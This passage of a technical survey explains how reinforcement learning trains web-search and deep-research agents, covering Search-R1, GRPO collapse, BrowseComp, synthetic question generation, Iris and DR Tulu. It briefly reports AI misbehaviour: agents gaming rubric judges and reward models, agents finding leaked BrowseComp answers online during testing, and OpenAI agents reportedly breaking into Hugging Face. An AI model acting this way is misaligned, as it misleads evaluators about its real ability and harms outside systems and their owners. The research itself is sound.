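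The researchers interpret the third search as the model checking its own answer. But the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, which looks more like confusion. The model had no incentive to avoid the extra search, since a correct answer earned a reward of 1 whether it took one search or three.

Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that many such searches are unnecessary. Their PPO agent made about two searches per question, regardless of the type of question. An agent they trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient that Nogueira and Cho used in 2017, averaged 1.02 searches on single-fact questions and 1.68 on multi-step ones. Both agents scored 52.0% on the single-fact questions, so PPO's second search didn't help there.

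### Why GRPO collapsed

GRPO learned faster than PPO in Search-R1, because PPO's value network first has to learn to make useful predictions. But after many steps GRPO's reward collapsed, so Jin and colleagues had to evaluate the last version saved before the collapse. GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO with three of the four starting models. With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model, GRPO scored 35.0% and PPO scored 43.1%. The reported gain of 41% therefore depends on the one case in which PPO did much better.

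For the same base model, the average score rose from 35.0% with five attempts per question in training to 36.3% with three and 41.0% with one. Using one attempt turns GRPO into REINFORCE. More attempts per question sped up learning but made training more likely to collapse.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the collapse to a fall in the probability of correct attempts. In one run, this probability declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. It then dropped sharply, the weight updates became extremely large, and training failed.

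Their explanation starts with how GRPO treats good searches in failed attempts. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts had retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct attempt. Identical queries get little net credit, as in the lighthouse example. Similar queries can do more harm, because lowering the probability of one wording also lowers the probability of others that the network represents in nearly the same way. The effect is strongest when the failed attempt was improbable, and each fall in confidence produces more improbable attempts, which lowers confidence further.

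Deng and colleagues tested this by applying a single GRPO update per question to models from different stages of training. The update is meant to make correct answers more likely, but late in training it made them less likely for more than half of the questions. They then added a penalty that applied only when an action became less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Training became stable, and scores rose by 37% in relative terms for the 7-billion-parameter model and 45% for the smaller one. This supports their explanation, though a penalty that slows changes might also help for other reasons.

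GRPO can still produce a good agent before it collapses. With a shorter prompt, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models scored 43.7% with REINFORCE, 43.3% with GRPO and 42.2% with PPO. These differences are small, but GRPO was again the least stable.

### R1-Searcher and ReSearch

R1-Searcher added a first stage that rewarded the model for using search, whether or not it found the answer. A second stage rewarded correct answers. The first stage addresses a weakness of Search-R1's reward, which can't teach a model that searching is useful unless the model sometimes searches and gets a better answer as a result.

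Jin, the leader of the Search-R1 project, worked with Yoon and other colleagues on *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's examples. It rarely searched early in training, so it had little experience of searching to learn from. With PPO it reached 34.4%, compared with 43.4% for an ordinary base model. With GRPO it collapsed to 10.0%, while the base model reached 42.0%. They attribute this to the reasoning model's difficulty in following the search format. In another experiment, they gave an agent a search engine that returned random passages, and it soon stopped searching.

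Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with GRPO on about 20,000 multi-step questions from MuSiQue. Like Jin and colleagues, they masked the search results and made five attempts at each question, but they gave partial credit:

- If the answer shares any words with the key, the reward is its token-level F1.
- If it shares none but the format is correct, the reward is 0.1.
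- Otherwise the reward is 0.

With this reward, the lighthouse attempts would earn 1, 0.8, 0.5, 1 and 0, and their advantages would be +0.9, +0.4, −0.4, +0.9 and −1.7. Training would now encourage the good searches behind "Port Ellery, Scotland". But the wrong town, "Port Marden", would get only a mild penalty because it shares a word with the right one. If every other attempt in the group gave no answer, training would even encourage "Port Marden".

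The 7-billion-parameter versions of ReSearch beat the best prompted method on each of four multi-step datasets, by an average of 15.8 points in exact match. They had not been trained on three of the four. When a judge model scored the answers on meaning, the average lead was 17.6 points. Better phrasing therefore cannot explain most of ReSearch's improvement, so it is less likely to be the main explanation for Search-R1's.

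Chen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did better than base models on most tests. Search-R1 had found the opposite with PPO at 7 billion parameters, but the same with GRPO, so the best starting model may depend on the training method.

In their example of a training attempt, the agent recovered from a bad query, which T5 had been unable to do in 2021. The agent had to find who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. Its first search returned pages about a different Martín Ramírez. The agent wrote that it had made a mistake, added "political party" to the query and gave the correct answer, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. It had no instructions in the prompt or demonstrations showing it how to do this. The reward did not depend on every step being right, though, because any Mexican party would have led to the same president.

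### Which parts of the recipes mattered

**Formatting.** Search-R1 had no format reward, but Jin and colleagues added one in a later study. A wrong answer in the right format earned a small reward, and a correct answer in the wrong format earned less than the full reward. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 30.3% to 38.9%, and its average on multi-step questions rose from about 17% to 31%. The larger base model gained 7 points with GRPO but almost nothing with PPO. Instruction-tuned models gained little at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and three of their four results were worse. A format reward seems to help mainly when a model has trouble using the search tool, which would also explain why the best agent had not needed one.

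They also tried a small reward for retrieving a passage that contained the answer, even if the agent answered wrongly. This did not consistently improve results, and it lowered the smaller model's PPO score from 38.9% to 34.0%.

**Exact match or F1.** Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent scored 42.2% after training on exact match and 39.1% after training on F1 alone, which gives partial credit. The exact-match agent did better even when they measured both by F1. During F1 training, the agent gave answers less and less often, though the answers it did give stayed about as accurate.

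Xu and colleagues explain that the agent got zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so it had no reason to keep trying. But exact match also gives zero in both cases, so this cannot fully explain why F1 did worse. They fixed the problem by subtracting 0.1 if the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched. The F1 agent then scored 42.9%. ReSearch gives a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, which also encourages the agent to answer and may be why F1 worked there.

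**A judge model instead of F1.** *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, is the broadest comparison of such choices. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model that could search and read the live web, trained it with GRPO, using F1 as the reward, and then changed one part of the recipe at a time. They tested each version on 1,176 questions from ten datasets and usually repeated the training three times.

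Their first change was to have a cheap judge model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, decide whether an answer meant the same as the key. The agent did substantially better than with F1 as the reward, and an even cheaper judge worked just as well. Some of the improvement may have come from making the training reward more like the test, since another Gemini model graded the test answers and the two models' grades matched 97.6% of the time. But the researchers also checked 100 of the test grades by hand and found strong agreement, so the agent was probably answering more questions correctly. Adding a format reward made almost no difference, as one would expect with an instruction-tuned model.

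**Replacing GRPO with RLOO.** Wan and colleagues next replaced GRPO with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one, the same ratio as in GRPO. But RLOO makes only one update from each batch of attempts, while GRPO makes several, so GRPO's later updates use attempts from an earlier version of the policy.

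Training with RLOO improved the model more than GRPO did with the same number of attempts. Removing GRPO's adjustments for response length and standard deviation did not improve its results. Wan and colleagues therefore attribute RLOO's advantage to its use of fresh attempts.

**Better questions.** They also added harder questions, which improved the score only slightly but led the agent to write longer responses and put more queries into each search. They then used a strong language model to remove questions with faulty answers, which made up 62% of the original training set and 39% of the harder questions. The model attempted each remaining question 256 times, and they kept those it answered correctly at least once but in no more than 50% of attempts for the original questions and 10% for the harder ones. Training on the 5,512 questions that remained worked better than training on the full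 mixture of 24,000.

Together, these changes raised the agent's average score from 61.4% to 69.9%. Letting it continue at test time after an error, such as a badly written tool call, raised this to 71.1%. Most of the improvement came from better rewards, training methods and questions, while the underlying model stayed the same. Wan and colleagues used only one model and stopped after 320 steps, so longer training or a larger model might change which choices matter most.

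Jin and colleagues' later study shows how much an agent's training depends on its search engine. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.1% after training and testing with random passages, 35.2% with BM25 and 43.0% with E5. With BM25, it learned to search more often to make up for the weaker results. In the original experiments, retrieving three passages per search gave a score of 43.1%, compared with 37.5% for one and 40.0% for five. One passage probably missed too much, while five brought in more irrelevant text.

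### Short answers from an old Wikipedia

Search-R1 and ReSearch both trained agents to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and gave them short passages to read. This made training cheap and repeatable, but it left out much of what makes browsing difficult, including recent events, conflicting news reports, pages written to mislead, and navigating websites.

The skills carried over to a better search engine. Jin and colleagues took an agent trained to search Wikipedia and connected it to Google without further training. Its score rose from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle and from 26.5% to 60.3% on a sample of short factual questions from SimpleQA. Its score on difficult science questions hardly changed, probably because those depend more on reasoning than on finding a fact.

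The reward also limited what the agents could learn. They trained on questions with short answers and were not rewarded for citing sources, comparing evidence or writing reports. They could also search badly and still answer correctly. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) identifies three faults in agents trained only on final answers: failing to search when they need to, repeating queries and writing invalid queries. Attempts with these faults found less relevant evidence and produced fewer correct answers. But hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so the comparison does not show how much correcting the faults would help.

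The agents' greatest limitation was how few searches they made. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 3-billion-parameter agents ended up making one search per question regardless of difficulty, and larger ones averaged two or fewer. OpenAI's deep research, by contrast, could continue for hundreds of steps.

Wan and colleagues tested the published agents on harder questions. Search-R1 answered 18.7% of the text-only questions in GAIA, and R1-Searcher answered 4.9%. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of very hard-to-find facts, they scored 0.6% and 0.8%. Agents trained on the live web did better on average across the ten datasets, but the one Wan and colleagues trained with all their improvements still answered only 6.2% of BrowseComp questions.

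## Long searches, synthetic questions and simulated webs, 2025 to 2026

Search-R1 made few searches and answered almost none of the questions on BrowseComp. By September 2026 the best open agents were answering more than 80% of them, sometimes after hundreds of steps. Most of these agents were still trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but researchers had changed the training questions, the model that training started from, what an agent does when its memory fills up and, most recently, the web it practises on.

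### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science and history, in April 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human "trainers" wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify.

The usual way to write such a question is to start with the answer and find several facts that together fit nothing else. Someone who started with Edmund Varley might ask for the engineer who designed a lighthouse, quarrelled with a bishop and died in the same year as his former apprentice. Checking that Varley fits takes a few minutes, but finding him could take days because the question contains no name to search for. The question about an EMNLP paper that Sun gave as an example of deep research's training has the same form.

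The writers checked that existing models, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of deep research, could not answer their questions. They also made a few simple searches to confirm that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. When OpenAI asked other trainers to try the questions, they gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

In OpenAI's first results, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without a browser and 1.9% with one. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without a browser, and deep research scored 51.5%. Web access therefore did little to help a model that had not learned to plan a long search.

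Scores on BrowseComp are now close to the maximum. By October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed 91.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 91.2% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Teams of agents did slightly better, with 92.2% for four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.3% for a group running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. These systems can search for a very long time. Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.8%, could use up to 10 million tokens, and AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter agent that scored 84.0%, could take up to 1,500 turns. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to the benchmark have also leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can find them during the test.

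BrowseComp's question format is well suited to training, although few people would ever ask such questions. An agent may have to read many pages to find the answer, but the grader only has to compare a name or a title with the answer key.

### DeepResearcher on the live web

Search-R1 had trained its agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In the same month that BrowseComp appeared, Zheng, Fu and colleagues published DeepResearcher, a 7-billion-parameter agent that learned by searching the live web. Its method was otherwise similar, using GRPO, a reward based on F1, and questions from existing datasets such as HotpotQA. A separate model read the web pages and passed the useful parts to the agent.

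The researchers reported gains of up to 28.9 points over prompted agents and up to 7.2 points over agents trained with a local collection of documents. These were the largest gains on any dataset, so the typical gain was smaller. The second figure is more informative because it compares two ways of training, rather than a trained agent with an untrained one.

Training on the live web was difficult. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, with up to ten tool calls per attempt, so one step could send about 41,000 requests. Search services charge for each request and limit how many a customer can make per second, and many websites block automated visitors or return errors. Zheng and colleagues used a cluster of 50 machines to handle the requests, retried the ones that failed, and stored search results for a week to avoid paying for the same search twice.

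A failed page load can also corrupt the training signal. If an agent chooses the right page but the site fails to load, the attempt may earn a reward of 0, and training then makes the agent less likely to repeat a good choice. These errors average out over enough attempts, but each extra attempt adds requests and fees.

The other obstacle was the training questions. Questions that take three steps don't require an agent to learn a 50-step search, and the datasets from before 2025 contained few that took more than three.

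### How to manufacture a hard question

Paying people to write thousands of BrowseComp-style questions for training was too expensive, so developers used language models instead. In WebExplorer, a project from September 2025, a model explored the web around a topic, wrote a question about its findings, and then repeatedly removed the most helpful clues or made them vaguer. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on these questions averaged about 16 turns per question by the end of its reinforcement learning.

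Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Iris*, describe a more systematic procedure, which uses the links between web pages. Applied to the invented world of the lighthouse, it might go like this:

1. **Choose an answer and collect linked pages.** The answer is Port Ellery. Its page links to pages about Edmund Varley, the Harrow Point lighthouse and Ada Penrose, a novelist whose father kept the light.
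2. **Extract the connections.** A model reduces the pages to a graph of people, places and relations: Penrose grew up in the lighthouse, Varley designed the lighthouse, and Varley was born in Port Ellery.
3. **Write a plain question.** "Where was the designer of the lighthouse in which Ada Penrose grew up born?" The question has to depend on a minimum number of relations, here three, and must not mention the answer.
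4. **Disguise the names.** "A novelist published all three of her books under her brother's name. In which town was the designer of her childhood home born?" Each description must avoid the name and any alias, but still fit only one person or thing.
5. **Test the question on a model.** The developers keep it only if the model fails without help and succeeds with the evidence.

With the plain question, an agent can search for "Ada Penrose" and follow the links. After step 4, it has to work out who the novelist was first. The number of relations is the same, but the first one is much harder to find.

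The test in step 5 has a simple definition. If q is the question, y is the answer, G is the graph and M is the model, the developers keep the question only when

M(q) ≠ y and M(q | G) = y

The first condition removes questions that the model can answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues had found that remembered or lucky answers could reinforce searches that contributed nothing, and this condition makes such answers rarer. The second removes questions whose answer does not follow from the evidence. If the question writer had confused Varley with his apprentice, for example, the model would probably give a different town even when given the graph, and the second condition would remove the question.

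A question that one lucky search could answer can still meet both conditions, because M attempts it without a search tool. *T-Search* (2026), another open search agent, has the model that wrote each question attempt it as a search agent, to find questions that are too easy. Because full searches take a lot of compute, *T-Search* first runs checks that need less.

Making sure that an answer is unique is harder. The graph contains only the intended novelist, so a model that reads it will find Port Ellery even if a second novelist elsewhere on the web also wrote three books under her brother's name. An agent that found the second novelist, traced the designer of her childhood home and gave his birthplace would be correct but receive 0. Disguising the names makes such duplicates more likely, because a description rules out other candidates less reliably than a name does.

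Answer keys can be wrong even when people write the questions. The Iris researchers found an example in BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese test modelled on BrowseComp, where one question leads to the second marriage of Sansa Stark, a character in the television series *Game of Thrones*. The key gives her husband's family as Lannister, which is correct only for her first marriage, so the Iris agent lost a point for correctly answering "Bolton". In training, the same error in the key would have taught the agent to avoid the search that led to the right answer.

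Synthetic questions can be better training material than human ones. While developing Tongyi DeepResearch, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried training an agent directly on the human-written BrowseComp test questions. It did substantially worse than one trained on their synthetic questions. They suspected that the human questions were noisier and that there were too few of them, about 1,200, to learn from.

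### Copying returns as a cold start

Harder questions bring back the problem Nogueira met in 2016, when his untrained agents almost never reached the right page. If every step must be correct and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete a four-step search in about 66% of attempts but a 40-step search in only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). With 16 attempts per question, it will fail every time on nearly four in five of the 40-step questions, and those questions will give GRPO no training signal. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 40-step search in about 30% of attempts, so almost every question will provide a signal.

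Real agents can recover from a bad step, so these figures overstate the difficulty. But they show why a small improvement before reinforcement learning can greatly improve long searches, and why Search-R1 did not need one for short questions.

The usual way to get that improvement is a cold start, in which the agent first copies successful trajectories, as the smaller versions of PaLM did for ReAct. Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba released in September 2025, used a cold start as one of several training stages. Alibaba took a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and continued its pretraining on large amounts of synthetic agent data. It then trained the model to copy filtered trajectories, and finally applied a version of GRPO. The reward was 1 or 0 for the final answer, with no separate reward for formatting because the model had learned the format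 from the trajectories. The finished agent scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, not far below OpenAI's deep research.

Developers still used the same two main stages a year later. *IterSynth* (2026) had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model search the live web and kept about 10,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to copy these before reinforcement learning. *T-Search* used about 8,000 questions per language for copying and another 2,000 for reinforcement learning. It also kept the productive early part of some trajectories that later went wrong, so that difficult questions would not disappear from the training data.

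A stronger model produces the demonstrations, and the developer keeps those whose answers match an answer key, so people don't have to record their browsing as they did for WebGPT. The developer does need access to a model that can already solve some of the questions.

### What Iris copies, and how it alternates

Iris-mini has 35 billion parameters and Iris-pro has 397 billion. Both started from Qwen models. Their developers filtered the teacher's trajectories more carefully than ReAct did, because a long trajectory can reach the right answer and still contain many bad searches.

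They first removed whole trajectories that had wrong answers, used too few tool calls or got stuck in a loop. To find loops, they compressed short stretches of the text. Repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary writing, so a stretch that compresses unusually well probably contains a loop, whatever the repeated phrase is.

A judge model then marked faulty turns in each remaining trajectory, such as redundant searches or calls to nonexistent tools. The developers kept these turns as context for later ones but excluded them from the loss, much as Search-R1 excluded retrieved passages. The judge had difficulty distinguishing a wasted search from a reasonable attempt that failed, so the developers let it exclude at most 10% of the turns in any trajectory.

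The developers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on live search, using a method similar to GRPO. Another Qwen model compared each final answer with the answer key and returned 1 or 0. It also summarised web pages for the agent. The developers ran this model on their own machines, so they did not have to pay an outside company for each judgment.

Long searches also waste computing time, because a few attempts take much longer than the rest. If 60 attempts finish in ten minutes and four take an hour, most processors sit idle for 50 minutes. The Iris developers start roughly twice as many attempts as they need and update the weights as soon as enough have finished. They pause the others and resume them after the update. An older version of the policy wrote the first part of a resumed attempt, so training corrects for the difference between each token's old and new probabilities.

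After a round of reinforcement learning, the developers again train the agent by copying, this time from its own successes. They choose questions that it answered correctly at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, they keep the shortest successful trajectory that meets a minimum number of tool calls. Suppose the agent made 16 attempts at the question about the novelist and succeeded in four, using 9, 31, 44 and 70 tool calls. With a minimum of 20 (an invented figure), the agent would copy the attempt with 31. The minimum rules out lucky guesses, and preferring the shortest attempt discourages pointless searching, which a reward of 1 or 0 does not penalize. Reinforcement learning then resumes, and the cycle repeats.

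As the agent improves, it starts to answer some questions more than half the time. These drop out of the copying stage, and questions it used to fail every time take their place. When few suitable questions remain, the developers know they can stop.

The argument for alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training is that reinforcement learning may make too little use of a rare success. This is plausible but not obvious, because GRPO already gives a rare success a large weight. However, GRPO normally uses the successful attempt in only one round of updates, and clipping limits its effect, whereas supervised training can reuse it. The experiments in *Iris* only compare ways of running the finished agent, so they do not show how much the alternation contributed.

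### When the agent runs out of room

The text a model can read at once is called its context, and its size is limited. Iris has a context of 256,000 tokens, and a long search can fill it before the agent finds the answer. WebGPT avoided this problem by starting fresh at every step and keeping only the quotes it had collected. Agents that keep the whole history eventually have to discard some of it.

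One simple strategy is to delete the entire history when the context is nearly full and start the question again. Another is to write a short summary of a failed attempt, so that the next one can avoid the same dead ends. Neither requires any training. The Iris researchers tested their agents on BrowseComp with and without these strategies and compared them with two other open agents, REDSearcher and FORT-Searcher. The scores are in per cent:

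| Agent | Parameters | No restarts | Delete history and restart | Both strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REDSearcher | 30 billion | 42.1 | 57.4 | not reported |
| FORT-Searcher | 30 billion | 55.9 | 72.2 | not reported |
| Iris-mini | 35 billion | 64.7 | 82.2 | 85.9 |
| Iris-pro | 397 billion | 72.6 | 88.6 | 90.3 |

Restarting added between 15 and 18 points to every agent's score. Without restarts, Iris-pro scored only 8 points higher than Iris-mini, though it has eleven times as many parameters. A restart is a little like another draw in best-of-n, except that the agent stops at its first answer, so no reward model picks among several.

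The gain was smaller on tests that depend less on long searches. On Humanity's Last Exam, restarting added 9 points for Iris-mini and 6 for Iris-pro. A larger context also reduces the benefit. Steel.dev lists Kimi K3 at 90.4% with a context of a million tokens and no other help, and at 91.2% when it condensed its history.

Claims about training methods that rest on BrowseComp scores therefore need care. Steel.dev reports that the Qwen model from which Iris-pro started scored 78.6% with the same strategy of deleting and restarting. If the two tests were otherwise comparable, all of Iris's additional training raised the score by about 10 points, less than the 16 points gained by letting the trained agent restart.

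### DR Tulu 2 and the simulated web

On 1 December 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter agent built from Qwen3.5-4B. Unlike Iris, it never copied a stronger model's trajectories or searched the live web during training.

Searching the live web had become very expensive as searches grew longer. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that a single attempt often takes more than 100 searches and a whole training run takes roughly 10 million. The first DR Tulu, which learned from rubrics, cost around $5,000 per run in search fees alone. Request limits were as much of a problem, since beyond a certain point extra processors only waited longer for results.

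Other developers had trained on local collections before, as Jin and colleagues did with Wikipedia. But their agents often did worse than those that had trained on the live web, as in Wan and colleagues' comparison. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, blame the collections. Developers had mostly taken whatever documents were available and then looked for questions to go with them. The Ai2 team instead built the questions and the collection together, using a system called DR-Anything:

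1. The developers supply a set of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as names or users' queries.
2. A research agent explores the documents from each starting point and takes notes, which the agent in training will not see.
3. From these notes, it writes a question and a way to grade the answer.
4. The system simulates the searches that an agent would probably make when trying to answer the question, and fetches the resulting pages from the real web once.
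5. These pages join the local collection, and all training searches use that collection.

The fourth step collects misleading pages as well as helpful ones. A collection with only the county history and the dictionary entry would make the lighthouse search far too easy. Simulated queries such as "Harrow Point lighthouse" would also add the ten tourist pages, and the agent would have to learn not to be misled by them.

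Chen, Faria and colleagues built three such environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and compared training in them with training on live search. They tested both versions on the live web:

| | Live web | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

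The model's accuracy was 27.5% before training. The agent trained in simulation scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained on the web itself. That lead is too small to show that simulation is the better way to train, but there is no sign that the agent lost anything by staying offline. Because simulation incurred less than 1/250 of the fees, it would have been worth recommending even if the two agents had tied.

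The savings also let Ai2 train the agent on longer attempts, each with up to 150 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open agents had trained with at most half that context, and some could make only 10 calls.

Security gives some developers another reason to keep training off the live web. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should train its most advanced models without internet access and built a stand-in for the web.

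DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 over ten tests of web, financial and scientific research. The best earlier open agent in Ai2's comparison, Tongyi DeepResearch with an added page summariser, averaged 39.6 with more than seven times as many parameters. DR Tulu 2 also came within one point of the general-purpose 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on science and finance also improved its results on tests outside those fields.

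DR Tulu 2 scored 44.6% on BrowseComp alone, about the same as Tongyi DeepResearch reported in 2025 but well below Iris-mini's 64.7% without restarts. The chart of rival agents at the front of Ai2's paper omits Iris, so "best earlier open agent" depends on which agents one counts. The gap between DR Tulu 2 and Iris-mini is weak evidence about cold starts, because Iris-mini is almost nine times as large.

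Qwen3.5-4B already answered more than a quarter of the questions before Ai2 began training it, so DR Tulu 2 does not show that an agent can learn long searches from nothing. Those correct answers gave reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on. Alibaba had presumably trained the model on examples of reasoning and tool use before releasing it. A cold start may be less necessary now because developers start from models that have already had similar training.

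Ai2's most surprising result, from Chen, Faria and colleagues, was that an agent trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger neural engine. A likely explanation is that a strong engine often returns the right page at the first attempt, so the agent gets little practice in rewording queries or trying another route. It may therefore give up too early on the live web, where first attempts fail more often.

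This appears to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that a Search-R1 agent did better with E5 than with BM25, but they tested each agent with the engine it had trained on. Their BM25 agent had also learned to search more often, but it still got poorer results from its engine during the test. Ai2 tested its agents on the same live web, where searching more often helped. The training engine can be too poor, though, since the agent that Jin and colleagues trained with random passages soon stopped searching altogether.

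## Rubrics, citation checks and rewards for single steps

Answer matching cannot grade a report on rent control, because there is no answer key. Where a key exists, an agent that guesses correctly from the last clue gets the same reward as one that checked every clue. From late 2025, researchers published several reward signals meant to address these two problems.

### Criteria that change during training

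OpenAI had used rubrics to train deep research but did not publish its method. DR Tulu, released in November 2025, was the first fully open agent trained directly to write long research reports. It has 8 billion parameters and is the predecessor of DR Tulu 2. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, give each criterion in a rubric a weight. A judge model grades the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the score is

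S = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ (positive weights)

Faults have negative weights. Suppose the rent control rubric has two positive criteria, each with a weight of 1, and a penalty of −1 for copying passages word for word. A report that fully meets one criterion, half meets the other and copies its sources scores (1 + 0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. Without the copying it would score 0.75.

The difficulty is writing good criteria for thousands of questions. A language model working from memory tends to write vague ones, such as "The report should discuss Varley's birthplace", which an agent can satisfy by inventing a town. "The report should state that Varley was born in Port Ellery" is harder to satisfy by invention, but the model writing it has to know the fact. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the rubric writer information that the agent lacked when it began its search:

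1. Before training, software searches for the question, and a language model writes criteria based on the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, including their search results, and adds up to five criteria. Some reward a strength that only certain attempts have, such as a relevant study that one of them found. Others penalise a fault.
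4. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades every report, one criterion at a time, and a version of GRPO updates the agent.
5. The software drops any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same grade. It keeps at most five of the others, choosing those whose grades vary most.

The last step follows from how GRPO compares reports within a group. If all eight reports discuss the supply of new housing, a criterion that requires this raises every score equally and cannot affect the comparison. But the rule selects criteria by how well they separate the reports, not by how important they are. A criterion that only one outstanding report meets has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for one that four of the eight meet, so it is more likely to be dropped.

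Searching made the criteria more specific. Of the criteria written from memory, 22% stated what a report should say, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training.

### Results on long reports

DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B and had a cold start on about 16,000 trajectories, most of them from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 open-ended questions. The table gives scores on four tests of long answers:

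| Agent | Scientific literature | Health | Scholarly questions | General reports | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu after the cold start | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
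| OpenAI's deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

(The paper gives 53.9 as the average after the cold start, but the four scores average 54.5.)

Search-R1's scores show that training on short answers had taught it little about writing reports. DR Tulu leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 15.6 points, partly because the literature test gives credit for citations, which Tongyi did not provide. On the other three tests, the lead averages 6.8 points.

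DR Tulu roughly matched OpenAI's agent and cost about $0.002 per question on the literature test, compared with $1.80. But judge models grade all four tests, mostly with rubrics, so the tests resemble DR Tulu's training. On 47 questions that medical experts helped write about disease-causing gene variants, systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the experts' facts, though DR Tulu remained competitive in the quality of its evidence.

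Reinforcement learning on long reports also improved the agent's short answers. Its average score on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training included no short-answer questions.

### Fixed rubrics and how they fail

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric in shorter runs of 500 steps, starting from an average score of 54.7. A single rubric for all questions, which required reports to be comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent, raised the average only to 54.8. Criteria written from memory for each question raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on a search raised it to 56.7.

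Training with the general rubric raised the literature score by 7 points but lowered the other three scores. The agent may have learned to exploit the judge, or the losses may simply have come from training only on scientific questions. Runs with the search-based criteria used the same questions and mostly avoided the losses, which suggests that the rubric was at least partly responsible.

A small experiment shows more directly what a fixed rubric can miss. The researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey article about a research field. The only criterion was that the article should mention the field's first paper. In some attempts the model instead wrote Python code to analyse a file of survey responses, which the fixed criterion did not penalise. In a second run with changing criteria, GPT-4.1 added penalties for irrelevant code, and the model wrote such code less often.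 The experiment used one question and no searching, so it only illustrates the problem. In full training runs, changing the criteria improved scores by up to two points, and the advantage grew as training continued.

The rubrics did not stop agents from gaming the reward. When the researchers skipped the cold start, the agent earned a higher reward in training than DR Tulu did but scored much lower on the tests. They suspect that it learned the particular scoring preferences of GPT-4.1-mini, or that a judge given eight poor reports chooses between them on superficial features. The result resembles the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured with learned reward models.

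### DR Tulu's judge and WebGPT's reward model

Both systems use a model to grade answers that have no key, but the two models do different jobs.

| | WebGPT's reward model | DR Tulu's judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The question and an answer with its quotes | The question, the report and one criterion |
| Origin of the criteria | OpenAI's instructions to labelers, learned indirectly from about 16,000 choices | A language model that reads search results and the agent's attempts |
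| Output | One score for the whole answer | A grade for each criterion |
| Likely ways to exploit it | Appealing style, or convincing quotes from one side | Unsupported statements that fit a criterion, or quirks of the judge model |

A developer can read a rubric and see what it rewards, but can't do that with the weights of a reward model. A rubric can also change during training without new human labels. However, no person compares the reports. If a page in the first search gives the wrong birthplace, the error can become a criterion, and training will then reward the agent for repeating it.

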